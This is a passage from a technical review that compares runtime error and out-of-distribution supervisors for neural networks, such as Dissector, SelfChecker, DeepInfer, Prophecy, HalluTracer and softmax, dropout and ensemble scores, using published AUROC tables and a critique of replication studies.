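Dissector cannot catch an error that every snapshot repeats. The sub-models learn from the same labels as the network, so the snapshots may well repeat a mistake caused by mislabelled training images. Like a distance score, Dissector can also miss an unfamiliar object whose activations match those of a known class. *Generalizing Neural Networks by Reflecting Deviating Data in Production* makes the related criticism that Dissector assumes the training and validation data are similar to the inputs the network will receive in operation.

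 The 2021 paper applies the same criticism to SelfChecker.

Li, Chen and Yang (2021), in *Estimating Predictive Uncertainty Under Program Data Distribution Shift*, tested how much this matters, using Java source code instead of images. One network predicted a method's name from its body. The researchers attached sub-models to two of its layers and tested it on newer versions of the same software, on other projects and on code by other programmers. In the table, the "errors" column is the AUROC for telling wrong predictions from right ones on ordinary data. The "shift" column is the AUROC for telling the changed data from the ordinary data:

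| Change in the code | Accuracy before and after | Errors | Shift | Shift expected from errors alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest version | 30.0%, 29.1% | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Other project, first pair | 28.5%, 27.3% | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Other project, second pair | 55.0%, 28.4% | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Other project, third pair | 47.4%, 20.1% | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Most different programmer | 45.7%, 23.3% | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

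Li and colleagues conclude that Dissector is insensitive to changes in the data, and that changed inputs need not make the layers disagree. The second conclusion is important, but the first is less damaging than it sounds. A score that responds only to errors can detect a change in the data only through the extra errors it causes. The last column of the table estimates how well such a score would do. Let p be the accuracy on ordinary data, q the accuracy on changed data and A the AUROC for errors. If right answers score alike in both sets, and wrong answers do too, the AUROC for the change is

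p(1 − q)A + (1 − p)q(1 − A) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)].

The first term covers pairs in which the network gets the ordinary input right and the changed one wrong, and the second covers the reverse. In the remaining pairs, it gets both right or both wrong, so the score does no better than chance. The estimates are close to Li and colleagues' measurements. Dissector seems to have behaved much like a pure error detector, which is what a supervisor should be. The newest version of the software hardly reduced accuracy, so a supervisor that rejected it for being new would have raised many false alarms.

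Dissector did much worse on the second network, which filled in missing code. Its AUROC for errors on ordinary data was between 0.61 and 0.64, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 for the largest softmax output. The network had only one layer after the embedding layer, which turns words into lists of numbers. Dissector could therefore take snapshots from only one layer, and could not check whether confidence rose from layer to layer.

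### Construction, settings and the limit to images

*Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (2024) criticises building the sub-models as manual and time-consuming. Engineers have to pick the layers, then attach a classifier to each and train it, and they will probably have to retrain the sub-models after changing the network. They can avoid picking layers by using all of them, as Li, Chen and colleagues did in *Uncertainty Awareness of Large Language Models Under Code Distribution Shifts* (2024), which trained a classification layer after every intermediate layer of CodeLlama-7B, a language model for code. However, using every layer means training and running more sub-models.

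Dissector also came without a threshold, so Xiao and colleagues used labelled validation data to choose one for each network. They picked the value with the highest F1-score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are true. The F1-score doesn't account for the consequences of rejecting an answer, which helps explain why Dissector rejected more than a fifth of the correct answers on CIFAR-100. A team whose fallback takes a lot of time or money would want a lower threshold and would catch fewer errors.

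Engineers also have to choose the weighting. Xiao and colleagues used validation data to find the best of the three types for each network. In the 2021 tests on Java code, Li and colleagues reported whichever type scored best. This may slightly overstate Dissector's performance, because an engineer has to choose a type before seeing the results.

Dissector also worked in tests on source code, so the 2024 criticism that it works only for image models is too broad. It does need a classifier, because its score uses the two highest class probabilities. Xiao and colleagues left it out of their self-driving experiments for this reason, since their network outputs a steering angle instead of class probabilities.

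Dissector can run on a language model, but it helped little in the CodeLlama study, where Li and colleagues averaged the snapshots' raw class scores and used the result as the model's prediction. Across two tasks and three kinds of change in the code, this raised the average F1-score by at most 0.7 percentage points over the unmodified model, and lowered it slightly in one case. Dissector also did little to bring the model's confidence into line with its accuracy. These tests used the snapshots as predictors, however, and a snapshot that predicts poorly may still give a useful warning when it disagrees with the model's final prediction.

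Rathnasuriya, Zhao and Yang (2025) provide better evidence for the idea outside images with a related tool, *CodeImprove*. They first tried ten existing confidence measures, such as the largest softmax output and disagreement within an ensemble, on three language models trained to find security vulnerabilities and other defects in programs. None of the measures exceeded an AUROC of 0.624 at detecting wrong predictions. The researchers suspected that these measures don't capture how the models' focus shifts between layers, for example from a program's structure to its variable names. CodeImprove therefore builds sub-models from intermediate layers, keeps the earlier layers fixed and checks how far the sub-models agree. Its validity score reached an AUROC of 0.924.

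CodeImprove has an unusual fallback for programs with low validity scores. It rewrites the program in ways that preserve its behaviour and searches for a version that scores higher. This raised accuracy by up to 8.78 percentage points. Scoring validity is harder here than in Dissector, because the search will favour any rewritten program that wrongly gets a high score.

Whether sub-models work as well on larger code models remains an open question. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *On-the-Fly Input Adaptation for Reliable Code Intelligence*, tested existing confidence measures on two seven-billion-parameter models. For vulnerability detection, the four measures they report had AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.62, and the ensemble did worse than the plain softmax output. They proposed sub-models as one remedy but had not finished building the system to test them.

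## Other checks for disagreement inside the network

Dissector requires engineers to train a small classifier on every layer they want to use. SelfChecker, built by Xiao and colleagues, instead infers a class from each layer by comparing the layer's activations with those of the training images. It also searches for the layers that give the most useful warnings and suggests another label when it rejects the network's label.

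### From densities to an alarm

SelfChecker first runs the training images through the trained network and records the activation vectors of every layer. For each combination of layer and true class, it then fits a kernel density estimate to the vectors, as the likelihood-based form of surprise adequacy does. A network with 16 layers and 10 classes needs 160 of these estimates.

When a new image arrives, each layer implies the class with the highest density at the image's activation vector. For the handwritten 6 from the previous section, the three layers imply 1, 6 and 6, while the network's output is 1. SelfChecker computes the share of layers that agree with the output:

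δ = (selected layers that imply the predicted class) / (selected layers)

If all three layers count, δ is 1/3. SelfChecker raises an alarm when half or more of the layers disagree with the output, so it rejects the 1. For the handwritten 3 that the network read correctly, two of the three layers agree with the output, so δ is 2/3 and SelfChecker accepts the answer.

SelfChecker's verdict depends on which layers it uses. With only the first layer, δ for the 6 would be 1 and SelfChecker would miss the error. For each predicted class, it therefore tries every combination of layers on validation images and keeps the one with the best F1-score. A 20-layer network has more than a million combinations.

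Searching for which layers to use is worth the effort. A 16-layer network misclassified 625 of 10,000 clothing images. Checking all the layers caught 209 of these errors and raised 230 false alarms, while checking only the selected layers caught 317 and raised 329 false alarms. The same number of layers picked at random caught 280 and raised 482.

### A second opinion on the label

SelfChecker runs another search to find an alternative label, which Xiao and colleagues call "advice". For each pair of predicted class and possible true class, it looks for the layers that best identify the true class. It also weights each pair by how common that mix-up was in the validation data, since a network may often confuse a 1 with a 7 but rarely with a 2. Each candidate class's score is the share of its layers that imply it, multiplied by the weight, and SelfChecker suggests the class with the highest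 score.

This step also corrects the alarms. If the advice matches the network's label, SelfChecker cancels the alarm. If the layers seemed to agree but the advice differs from the network's label, it raises one. For a 20-layer network on the clothing pictures, the correction cut false alarms from 323 to 91, while true alarms fell only from 402 to 376.

The advice is much less useful. On CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy of a small network, ConvNet, from 80.45% to 80.63%, a net gain of 18 correct labels in 10,000 images. The published rates imply about 1,210 true alarms and 164 false ones. Following the advice after a false alarm always replaces a right label with a wrong one, so the advice must have been right after about 182 of the true alarms, or 15%. On CIFAR-100, following the advice lowered accuracy by about 0.65 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues attribute this partly to having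 only 100 validation images per class, and found that the advice helped when there were more than 200. A system with any other safe fallback should probably use that instead of the advice.

### Tests against three other supervisors

Xiao and colleagues tested SelfChecker on digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three types of network, in ten combinations. ConfidNet, one of the rivals, is a second network that learns to estimate the probability that the first one gives to the true class. The table shows averages, some of them calculated from the published results:

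| Supervisor | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | F1-score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 60.56% | 2.04% | 68.07% | 34.98 ms |
| Dissector | 60.13% | 7.7% | 57.83% | 50.47 ms |
| ConfidNet | 54.30% | 4.0% | 59.30% | 1.1 ms |
| SelfOracle | 10.65% | 5.3% | 10.25% | 1.4 ms |

SelfChecker and Dissector caught almost the same share of errors, but SelfChecker raised far fewer false alarms. The gap was widest on CIFAR-100, where SelfChecker rejected about 7% of correct answers and Dissector more than 21%. However, the experiment tested each tool at only one setting. With a stricter threshold, Dissector would raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer errors.

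ConfidNet was fast but had few mistakes to learn from, because a trained network gets most of its training images right. SelfOracle's poor result is unsurprising because its autoencoder looks for unfamiliar images in a video stream, and the test used single images much like the training data.

The comparison with SelfOracle was fairer on SelfOracle's own driving recordings. To use SelfChecker there, the researchers replaced the classes with a yes-or-no label for whether a steering angle was normal. SelfChecker caught 99% and 93% of the failures of two driving networks, compared with 77% and 81% for SelfOracle, at similar false alarm rates. On the first network, about two in three alarms from either tool were false. Each SelfChecker check took more than 60 milliseconds because it covers 32 frames, and Xiao and colleagues say checks must be faster for real-time driving.

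### Learnt assertions

An assertion in an ordinary program checks a condition between two steps and reports a fault if the condition is false. *Data Sanity Check for Deep Learning Systems via Learnt Assertions* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes SaneDL, a tool that does something similar between a network's layers. SaneDL attaches autoencoders to several layers and trains them to reconstruct the activations that the training images produce there. An input fails if its reconstruction error at any of these layers exceeds a threshold, which is two to four times that autoencoder's average error on the training data. For example, if the average error is 0.02 and the multiple is 3, the threshold is 0.06.

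SaneDL detected over 99% of handwritten digits sent to clothing classifiers and rejected about 2% of the clothing images. It detected 93% to 95% of company logos sent to traffic-sign classifiers, but rejected 8% to 10% of ordinary test images. These are easy cases, since a digit looks nothing like a shoe. SaneDL also never compares a layer's output with the network's answer, so a wrong label for an ordinary-looking shoe could pass every assertion.

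### Working backwards from the output

*Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* presents DeepInfer, which uses an idea from program verification called the weakest precondition, the least demanding condition on a program's input that guarantees a desired condition on its output. DeepInfer starts with the requirement that the network's output be at least 0.95 and works back through the layers to a condition on each input feature, such as a patient's blood glucose.

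Suppose the last step of a network turns a raw score s into an output between 0 and 1 with the function 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). An output of at least 0.95 requires s to be at least 2.94. If s = 2x + 1, then x must be at least 0.97. A real layer that turns eight numbers into one has no unique inverse, so DeepInfer approximates one by least squares. The published rules also keep the direction of each inequality, although a negative weight should reverse it. For example, if s were 1 − 2x, x would have to be at most −0.97. The conditions are therefore not guarantees, and a violation is at best a statistical warning.

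DeepInfer counts violations of these conditions at runtime, compares the counts with averages from validation data, and labels the prediction correct, incorrect or uncertain. Its developers tested it on 29 small networks that use tables of numbers for tasks such as predicting diabetes or credit risk. For the more accurate networks, they report a recall of 0.98 and an F1-score of 0.84, compared with 0.59 and 0.52 for SelfChecker.

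Accepting correct predictions raises these scores. One diabetes network was right for 119 patients and wrong for 34. DeepInfer accepted 118 of the right answers and 33 of the wrong ones, for an F1-score of 0.87. Accepting every answer would have given the same score. According to the published false positive rates, DeepInfer accepted more than 80% of the wrong predictions for 24 of the 29 networks.

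The developers also report a correlation of 0.88 between violations and wrong predictions. They seem to have calculated it from each network's totals, though the test sets ranged from 153 to 2,116 records. Larger test sets contain more violations and more wrong predictions, so the correlation is weak evidence that a violation predicts an error.

### Rules for right and wrong answers

The tool described in *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) finds conditions on neurons instead of input features. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced these conditions as "layer properties", which are patterns of neuron values in one layer that imply something about the output. The tool learns them with a decision tree, which splits the recorded activations using tests such as whether neuron 7 is above 0.7. Each path through the tree that ends in a group with a single label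 becomes a rule.

To build a supervisor, engineers label each recorded input by whether the network got it right, and Prophecy learns one decision tree per layer. Each tree classifies a new prediction as correct or incorrect. The majority decides, and a tie counts as uncertain. Prophecy checks for activations that accompanied past mistakes, whereas SelfChecker checks which class each layer suggests.

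Some rules can be formally proved. In a network that classifies digits, a rule for the digit 5 covered 4,332 training images, and a solver proved in 15 seconds that the network outputs 5 throughout the region around their activations. But the rule applies to a layer with one neuron per digit, and it mostly requires a high value for the 5 neuron and lower values for the others. The 2019 paper had already warned that properties of layers too close to the output can be uninteresting. For a rule about the digit 2 in the previous layer, the solver ruled out six of the nine other digits and ran out of time on the remaining three. As with the proofs about boxes, even a complete proof would not show that the label is right.

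Rules for mistakes are harder to learn because there are fewer mistakes to learn from. In the same network, one such rule was right 80% of the time on new images but covered only 30% of the errors.

Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on CLIP, which chose between the captions "car" and "truck". They used 400 images that CLIP got right and all 97 that it got wrong, and recorded 263,168 activation values for each image. Neither of the resulting rules clearly beats guessing on the held-out images, although the researchers see potential in them. The rule for correct answers was right 67% of the time, the same as the share of held-out images that CLIP got right. The rule for wrong answers flagged 11 images, of which four were errors, while about a third of all the held-out images were errors. With so many neurons and so few images, a decision tree can easily find conditions that fit the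 training examples by chance.

### An attempt to reproduce the results

In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024), Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues tried to rerun SelfChecker and DeepInfer, then compared both with Prophecy. Two of the four researchers had helped develop Prophecy, which nobody had used to predict errors before.

SelfChecker's published files included only one network, ConvNet on CIFAR-10. SelfChecker caught 64.0% of that network's errors and rejected 3.0% of its correct answers, close to the original 61.9% and 2.0%.

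DeepInfer was harder to reproduce. Its verdicts matched the published ones for the diabetes and house-price networks but not for the bank-marketing and credit networks. For the bank data, even the number of correct predictions differed. The original paper gives 1,072 for the first bank network, while the rerun found 1,713, which fits that network's stated accuracy of 81%. The bank scripts were missing a branch of code, and the credit scripts read stored values from a file. The researchers gave up on reproducing the effectiveness results, partly because the names of two network files were swapped between folders.

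The published metrics also differed in meaning. The SelfChecker paper counts a wrong prediction as a positive, so a true positive is an error caught. The DeepInfer paper says it follows the same convention, but its numbers fit the opposite one, in which a true positive is a correct prediction accepted. A supervisor can then get a high true positive rate by accepting almost every prediction.

Pinconschi and colleagues built two tools to put the comparison on a common footing. TrustBench prepares datasets and networks in a standard way, and TrustDNN runs each supervisor as a plug-in and measures its results, time and memory. Their main metric is the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. With TP for true alarms, FP for false alarms, FN for missed errors and TN for correct predictions accepted, it is

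MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect supervisor scores 1, and one whose alarms are unrelated to errors scores 0. The supervisor in the earlier example, with 80 true alarms, 90 false alarms, 20 missed errors and 810 accepted correct predictions, scores 0.56.

Only Prophecy ran on both images and tabular data without changes. DeepInfer stopped with an error on images, so the researchers moved its conditions to an inner layer and skipped layers it could not process. SelfChecker's density estimates failed on the tabular data until the researchers stabilised the calculation.

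They concluded that DeepInfer did best on average and matched SelfChecker on images. The published counts don't support this. ConvNet made 1,955 errors on 10,000 test images, so no supervisor could raise more true alarms than that, yet the results credit DeepInfer with 3,938. The true and false alarms appear to have switched places, for both DeepInfer and Prophecy. Switching them back makes the counts match the number of errors and changes the MCC considerably:

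| Supervisor | Images, published | Images, corrected | Tables, published | Tables, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.33 | unclear |
| DeepInfer | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.41 | −0.05 |
| Prophecy | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Prophecy, balanced training data | 0.50 | 0.47 | not tested | not tested |

SelfChecker's results on tabular data have a different problem. For every network, they list 538 errors among the 1,058 bank records, although ten of the twelve networks got only about 200 wrong. The figure 538 is probably the number of records in one of the two classes. Such a mistake would have been harder to notice because the researchers could extract only summary counts from SelfChecker, not its decision on each input.

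In the corrected figures, SelfChecker is clearly the best of the three on images, and DeepInfer does no better than chance on the kind of data it was designed for. Prophecy improves greatly on images when its training data contain equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. All the image results come from one network.

SelfChecker's better performance required far more computation. Preparing it for CIFAR-10 took 32 minutes and about 40 gigabytes of memory, compared with two minutes and four gigabytes for Prophecy. Checking each test image took about 135 milliseconds, five times as long as Xiao and colleagues had measured on a different computer.

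### Pooling evidence in language models

A language model's answer is free text and has no fixed list of classes, so a supervisor can't check whether each layer predicts the same class as the final output. One solution is to train a classifier on each layer to predict directly whether a text is true. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this prediction before the model writes the first word of its answer.

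HalluTracer reads the activations at the last token of the prompt. Each layer of the model contains several attention heads, components that combine information from different parts of the text. HalluTracer trains a simple classifier, or probe, on every head and keeps the best one in each layer. Each probe gives a raw score L, which is higher when the text is more likely to be false. The final score is the average over all m layers:

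L̄ = (1/m) · Σ L_l

HalluTracer pools the layers' evidence without measuring their disagreement, so layer scores of 0, 1 and 2 give the same result as scores of 1, 1 and 1.

Guo and colleagues tested whether disagreement between layers would improve on the average of their scores. They gave a classifier the average and measures of how much the scores rose, fell and spread out across the layers. Over 18 combinations of model and dataset, this improved the AUROC by at most 0.6 percentage points. A classifier that also received every layer's score and the differences between neighbouring layers sometimes did worse than the average alone. The differences contained information about truth, but the average already captured most of it.

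Averaging the scores across layers gave a mean AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.875 for the best single layer chosen on the training data. Learning a separate weight for each layer gave 0.896. When only a sixteenth of the data was used to learn the weights, the weighted score fell 0.2 to 9.2 percentage points below the plain average.

This is not strong evidence against SelfChecker or Dissector. Each HalluTracer probe is trained on labelled true and false examples, so its score alone can warn of an error. In an image classifier, a layer's prediction of "6" signals a problem only if it differs from the network's output, so the supervisor has to compare the two. CodeImprove, the tool for code models in the previous section, does measure agreement between layers, and it detected wrong predictions well.

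Guo and colleagues describe two approaches in other recent work on language models. EAGLE, from 2026, averages the raw word scores from different layers while a model evaluates its own answer, and some probes for deception average their probabilities over selected layers. Several methods from 2025 instead track how information or meaning changes from layer to layer.

HalluTracer had the highest AUROC in 23 of 24 comparisons with other detectors, across six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. However, three of the four datasets tested whether detectors could use the model's activations to identify false statements in the prompt. A supervisor has to predict errors in the model's own answers, and only the fourth dataset, TruthfulQA, tested this. HalluTracer's AUROC on TruthfulQA ranged from 0.71 to 0.81, with another language model judging which answers were wrong.

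## How the supervisors compare with each other and with plain confidence scores

Most of the supervisors described so far need stored activation vectors, extra classifiers or a second network. A classifier already produces softmax outputs with every prediction, so a more elaborate supervisor is worth building only if it works better than those outputs.

### The simple scores

The simplest score is the largest softmax output. Two variants use more of the outputs. One is the gap between the two largest, and the other is the entropy, which is highest when all the outputs are equal. The entropy is calculated as in the air-taxi supervisor, but from the softmax outputs. Suppose a network with three classes gives image A outputs of 0.50, 0.50 and 0, and image B outputs of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The largest output is the same for both. A looks more doubtful by the gap, which is 0 for A and 0.25 for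 B, but B looks more doubtful by the entropy, which is 1 bit for A and 1.5 bits for B. In practice the three scores usually perform almost identically.

All three inherit softmax's misplaced confidence in unfamiliar inputs. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that softmax's largest output can also be too low for a familiar input near the boundary between two classes. Misleading backgrounds make both problems worse. For example, a network that relies on water to recognise ships might label a floating crate a ship with high confidence but give a ship in dry dock low confidence.

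Other scores compare several answers for the same input. Many networks train with dropout, which sets random neurons to zero on each pass so that the network does not depend too much on any of them. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training. If they leave it on and run the same image 20 times, they get 20 slightly different answers, and the spread indicates how uncertain the prediction is. An ensemble gets its answers from separately trained networks. Both methods need several runs per prediction, but an ensemble also requires training and storing several networks.

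The supervisor can average the softmax outputs from all the runs, or use the variation ratio, the share of runs that favour a class other than the overall answer. A third option, mutual information, tries to isolate disagreement:

MI = entropy of the average outputs − average entropy of the outputs

Suppose two networks each assign an image of a digit a probability of 0.5 for "1" and 0.5 for "4". Their average output and their individual outputs all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. If one network instead assigns all its probability to "1" and the other to "4", the average is the same, but each network's entropy is 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Mutual information should therefore rise when the networks lack knowledge, but not when an image is ambiguous to all of them.

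Softmax scores need classes, but dropout, like the ensembles of steering networks, also works without them.

### Softmax, dropout and ensembles

Weiss and Tonella compared these methods on digits, CIFAR-10, European traffic signs and ImageNet. They trained 246 networks, with up to 50 in an ensemble. For ImageNet, they used eight ready-made networks and no ensembles. They tested every method on both ordinary and artificially corrupted images.

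The table shows results for corrupted images, with thresholds meant to reject 10% of the correct answers on ordinary images. Each of the last three cells gives the accuracy on accepted images, then the share of images accepted. Dropout and ensembles use the average softmax output.

| Corrupted images | Single network, no supervisor | Largest softmax output | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
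| Digits | 76% | 96%, 49% | 96%, 49% | 96%, 46% |
| Traffic signs | 78% | 97%, 70% | 98%, 65% | 99%, 63% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 89%, 82% | 90%, 83% | 93%, 83% |
| ImageNet | 50% | 75%, 54% | 76%, 52% | – |

The three methods hardly differ. All of them greatly improve accuracy on the digits but accept only about half the images. The published figures imply that the softmax supervisor rejected about 38% of the correct answers on corrupted digits, nearly four times the intended rate. The CIFAR-10 test was easier than it looks because the corruption barely reduced the network's accuracy.

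To rank the methods, Weiss and Tonella combined accuracy on accepted images with the share accepted:

S₁ = 2 / (1/accuracy + 1/share accepted)

No method was best in every case. Out of 15 combinations of method and score, ensembles with the variation ratio had the best average rank, 2.8. The largest softmax output had an average rank of 6.2, and the dropout scores ranged from 6.1 to 7.3. Networks whose weights are probability distributions came last and sometimes failed to train. Weiss and Tonella recommend ensembles when there is enough computing power and consider softmax a good compromise otherwise. About 20 runs or networks were enough for most scores.

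Ensembles have a less clear lead than their ranking suggests, because it depends on using the variation ratio as the score. With the other three scores, their average ranks were 6.1 to 7.6, about the same as plain softmax. The variation ratio takes only a limited number of values, so engineers can't set its threshold exactly. On ordinary digits it accepted 95% of the images, compared with 88% for the other ensemble scores, and a higher acceptance rate counts in a supervisor's favor under S₁. The advantage of ensembles was more convincing on CIFAR-10, where they classified 86% of images correctly before rejecting any, compared with 82% for a single network.

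Weiss and Tonella's first guideline is to use a supervisor, because it is always effective. This standard is easy to meet, since any score even slightly related to errors will raise the accuracy on accepted images.

### Deliberately ambiguous images

That comparison left out distance scores. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) tested 16 supervisors, including distance scores, Dissector and an autoencoder, to see whether they detect images that could belong to two classes. Ordinary test sets contain few such images. Among the 300 test digits with the highest softmax entropy, the researchers found only 18 that looked potentially ambiguous.

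The researchers therefore made their own ambiguous images. For each pair of classes, such as 3 and 8, they trained autoencoders whose codes put the two classes in clusters with empty space between them. Decoding a point from that space produces an image with features of both classes. A second part of the autoencoder estimates the probability of each class, and the researchers kept only test images whose two probabilities differed by at most 0.25.

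They also added 20,000 such images to the training data, so that the test images would be ambiguous without being unfamiliar. The networks' top answer was then correct only 53% of the time, but the right digit was among their top two answers 98% of the time.

The other bad inputs were adversarial images, corrupted images and "invalid" images, which were pictures of clothing given to a digit network or pictures of digits given to a clothing network. Each cell gives the AUROC for the digit networks, then for the clothing networks. The researchers did not test ensembles on adversarial images, because the attacks target a single network.

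| Score | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax output | 0.96, 0.91 | 0.79, 0.61 | 0.78, 0.71 | 0.79, 0.73 |
| Dropout, average softmax | 0.96, 0.91 | 0.79, 0.61 | 0.80, 0.73 | 0.80, 0.77 |
| Ensemble, average softmax | 0.97, 0.90 | – | 0.84, 0.75 | 0.85, 0.64 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.84, 0.57 | – | 0.84, 0.76 | 0.88, 0.70 |
| Dissector | 0.95, 0.88 | 0.79, 0.68 | 0.76, 0.72 | 0.79, 0.75 |
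| Surprise adequacy, distance-based | 0.48, 0.31 | 0.93, 0.85 | 0.87, 0.85 | 0.98, 0.90 |
| Surprise adequacy, likelihood-based | 0.17, 0.16 | 0.78, 0.75 | 0.73, 0.74 | 0.77, 0.86 |
| Surprise adequacy, Mahalanobis | 0.31, 0.32 | 0.94, 0.86 | 0.87, 0.83 | 0.98, 0.95 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62, 0.53 | 0.95, 0.80 | 0.84, 0.77 | 1.00, 0.49 |

Softmax works very well on ambiguous images and only moderately on the rest. Surprise adequacy does worse on ambiguous images than on the rest, and usually rates them as more familiar than ordinary ones. This may be because generated images vary less than real ones, so their activation vectors lie close to those of the 20,000 similar images in the training data.

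Distance therefore provides information that softmax lacks, at least on these simple images. Disagreement between layers adds much less, since Dissector's results are close to those of the largest softmax output in every column. This may not hold for other networks, because CodeImprove, which also compares layers, did far better than softmax on programs.

The autoencoder flagged almost all clothing images as outliers when they were given to a network trained on digits, but it did no better than chance at flagging digits given to a network trained on clothing. This fits the earlier finding that autoencoders trained on richer data also learn to reconstruct outliers.

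Weiss and colleagues conclude that developers need several supervisors to cover all four kinds of input. To show why it helps to know which kind has occurred, they describe a program that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If an implant makes the program's prediction unreliable, a doctor can label the image. If the image is ambiguous, the program can report a probability, and the patient can decide whether to have more tests. If the image is not an ultrasound, the program should not give a prediction.

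The test is limited because, like the replication of surprise adequacy, it measures how well the supervisors recognise altered images rather than the network's errors. Many of the ambiguous clothing images, such as a cross between a shoe and a bag, also could never occur in real life.

### The same supervisor on different networks

The 2019 framework of Henriksson and colleagues was an early attempt to compare supervisors on equal terms. It combines four datasets into six test cases. Two use small images, with handwritten digits set against characters from other alphabets and CIFAR-10 against Tiny ImageNet. Two use simulated driving on a sunny motorway, set against fog in one case and city streets in the other. The last two use real daytime driving, set against night in one case and rain in the other.

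The framework has seven metrics because a single one can hide a serious weakness. The softmax supervisor had an AUROC of 0.857 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, but it caught only 28% of the outliers (the Tiny ImageNet images) when false alarms were limited to 5%. To restore the network's original accuracy on the mixed images, it could accept only 23% of them, although half came from CIFAR-10. An autoencoder separated the simulated motorway perfectly from both fog and city streets. Its AUROC was 1 in both cases, which does not show that the city images were closer to the boundary.

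In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021) then examined how a supervisor's performance depends on the network it supervises. They trained two types of network on CIFAR-10 and tested the supervisors after every tenth pass through the training data. AUROC rose almost in line with the network's accuracy. For one type, better training methods raised accuracy from 89.8% to 94.6% and the softmax supervisor's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.87. Late in training, however, the networks began to overfit the training images. Their accuracy still rose slightly, but the supervisors missed more outliers.

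An extended study, *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022), tested three supervisors on four networks. The supervisors were plain softmax; ODIN, which rescales the softmax outputs after slightly altering the image; and OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" class based on distances from the training data. Among networks whose accuracy differed by less than 0.1 percentage points, AUROC varied by as much as 10 percentage points on Tiny ImageNet and 20 on photographs of house numbers. Poorly chosen settings could explain the variation for ODIN and OpenMax, but results for plain softmax also varied, and it has no settings.

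Plain softmax detected images of pure random noise with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.99 on three of the networks. On the fourth, VGG-16, it scored 0.33, so that network was usually more confident about noise than about real photographs. ODIN and OpenMax did even worse on VGG-16, scoring 0.06 each. Retraining can therefore degrade even a plain softmax supervisor, as it can one based on surprise adequacy.

### Unfamiliar inputs or errors

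Henriksson's tests score supervisors on how well they detect unfamiliar images. Guérin and colleagues would instead score them on the network's errors, and warn that very good results at out-of-distribution detection can give a false impression of safety. The accuracies from their brightness experiment show how much the two goals can differ.

Suppose a supervisor could perfectly separate 1,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs from 1,000 with doubled brightness, but couldn't tell images within a group apart. It would have an AUROC of 1 as an OOD detector, but only 0.65 as an error detector. At the measured accuracies, the network gets 63 of the ordinary photographs and 196 of the bright ones wrong, so a supervisor that rejects all the bright photographs catches 196 errors, misses 63 and rejects 804 correct answers. If the brightness is quadrupled instead, the network gets most of the bright photographs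 wrong, and the AUROC for error detection rises to 0.81.

There is still a good case for OOD detection. When an object belongs to none of the network's classes, like the dog on the road, detecting the unfamiliar object and detecting the error are the same task. Engineers also need labelled errors to measure how many a supervisor catches, and they can collect these only under conditions they have thought of. Nobody has measured the network's error rate under other conditions, so engineers have no evidence for trusting it there, and rejecting the input may be the responsible choice even if the network happens to be right.

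This argument supports running an OOD check, but it does not show that the check's AUROC measures safety. Ferreira and colleagues, whose group includes Guérin, take a sensible middle position. They judge a supervisor by the errors it catches, but want engineers to test it against every threat that a safety analysis identifies, because a supervisor that works well against one threat may fail against another. The dispute is also more about how to test supervisors than how to design them since, as Dario and colleagues note, many detectors built to find unfamiliar data can also be used to predict errors.

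The European aviation regulator's guidance distinguishes between monitoring a network's input, its output and its "situation representation", the network's internal picture of the scene. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* argues that the situation representation still lacks a monitor, and proposes its check for missing internal features as one. Engineers would have to count errors to find out whether this check catches more of them.

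Some supervisors do badly even at detecting unfamiliar data. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira and Guiochet, 2021) tested three on 79 datasets that covered new classes, noise, anomalies, shifts in the data and adversarial attacks. The supervisors were no more accurate than random guessing, which is much worse than most published AUROCs suggest. Unsuitable thresholds may explain part of the difference.

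### Does the answer survive a small change?

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tests another intuitive idea, that a reliable prediction should survive a harmless change to the image. The study uses six very slightly altered copies of each image: one rotated by two degrees, one brightened, one with higher contrast, one blurred, one with added noise and one compressed. The consistency score is the average of the share of copies that keep the original label and 1 minus the average change in the largest softmax output. If five of the six copies keep the label and the largest output changes by 0.06 on average, the score is (0.83 + 0.94) / 2, or about 0.89.

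On ordinary images, the share of copies that kept the label was worse at detecting errors than the largest softmax output in every family of networks. For convolutional networks with fixed pretrained layers, its average AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for softmax, and the check took 8 to 15 times as much computation. For networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, the gap was smaller, at 0.904 compared with 0.920. Among predictions with a softmax output of at least 0.90, where a second check would be most useful, it was no better than chance at detecting errors.

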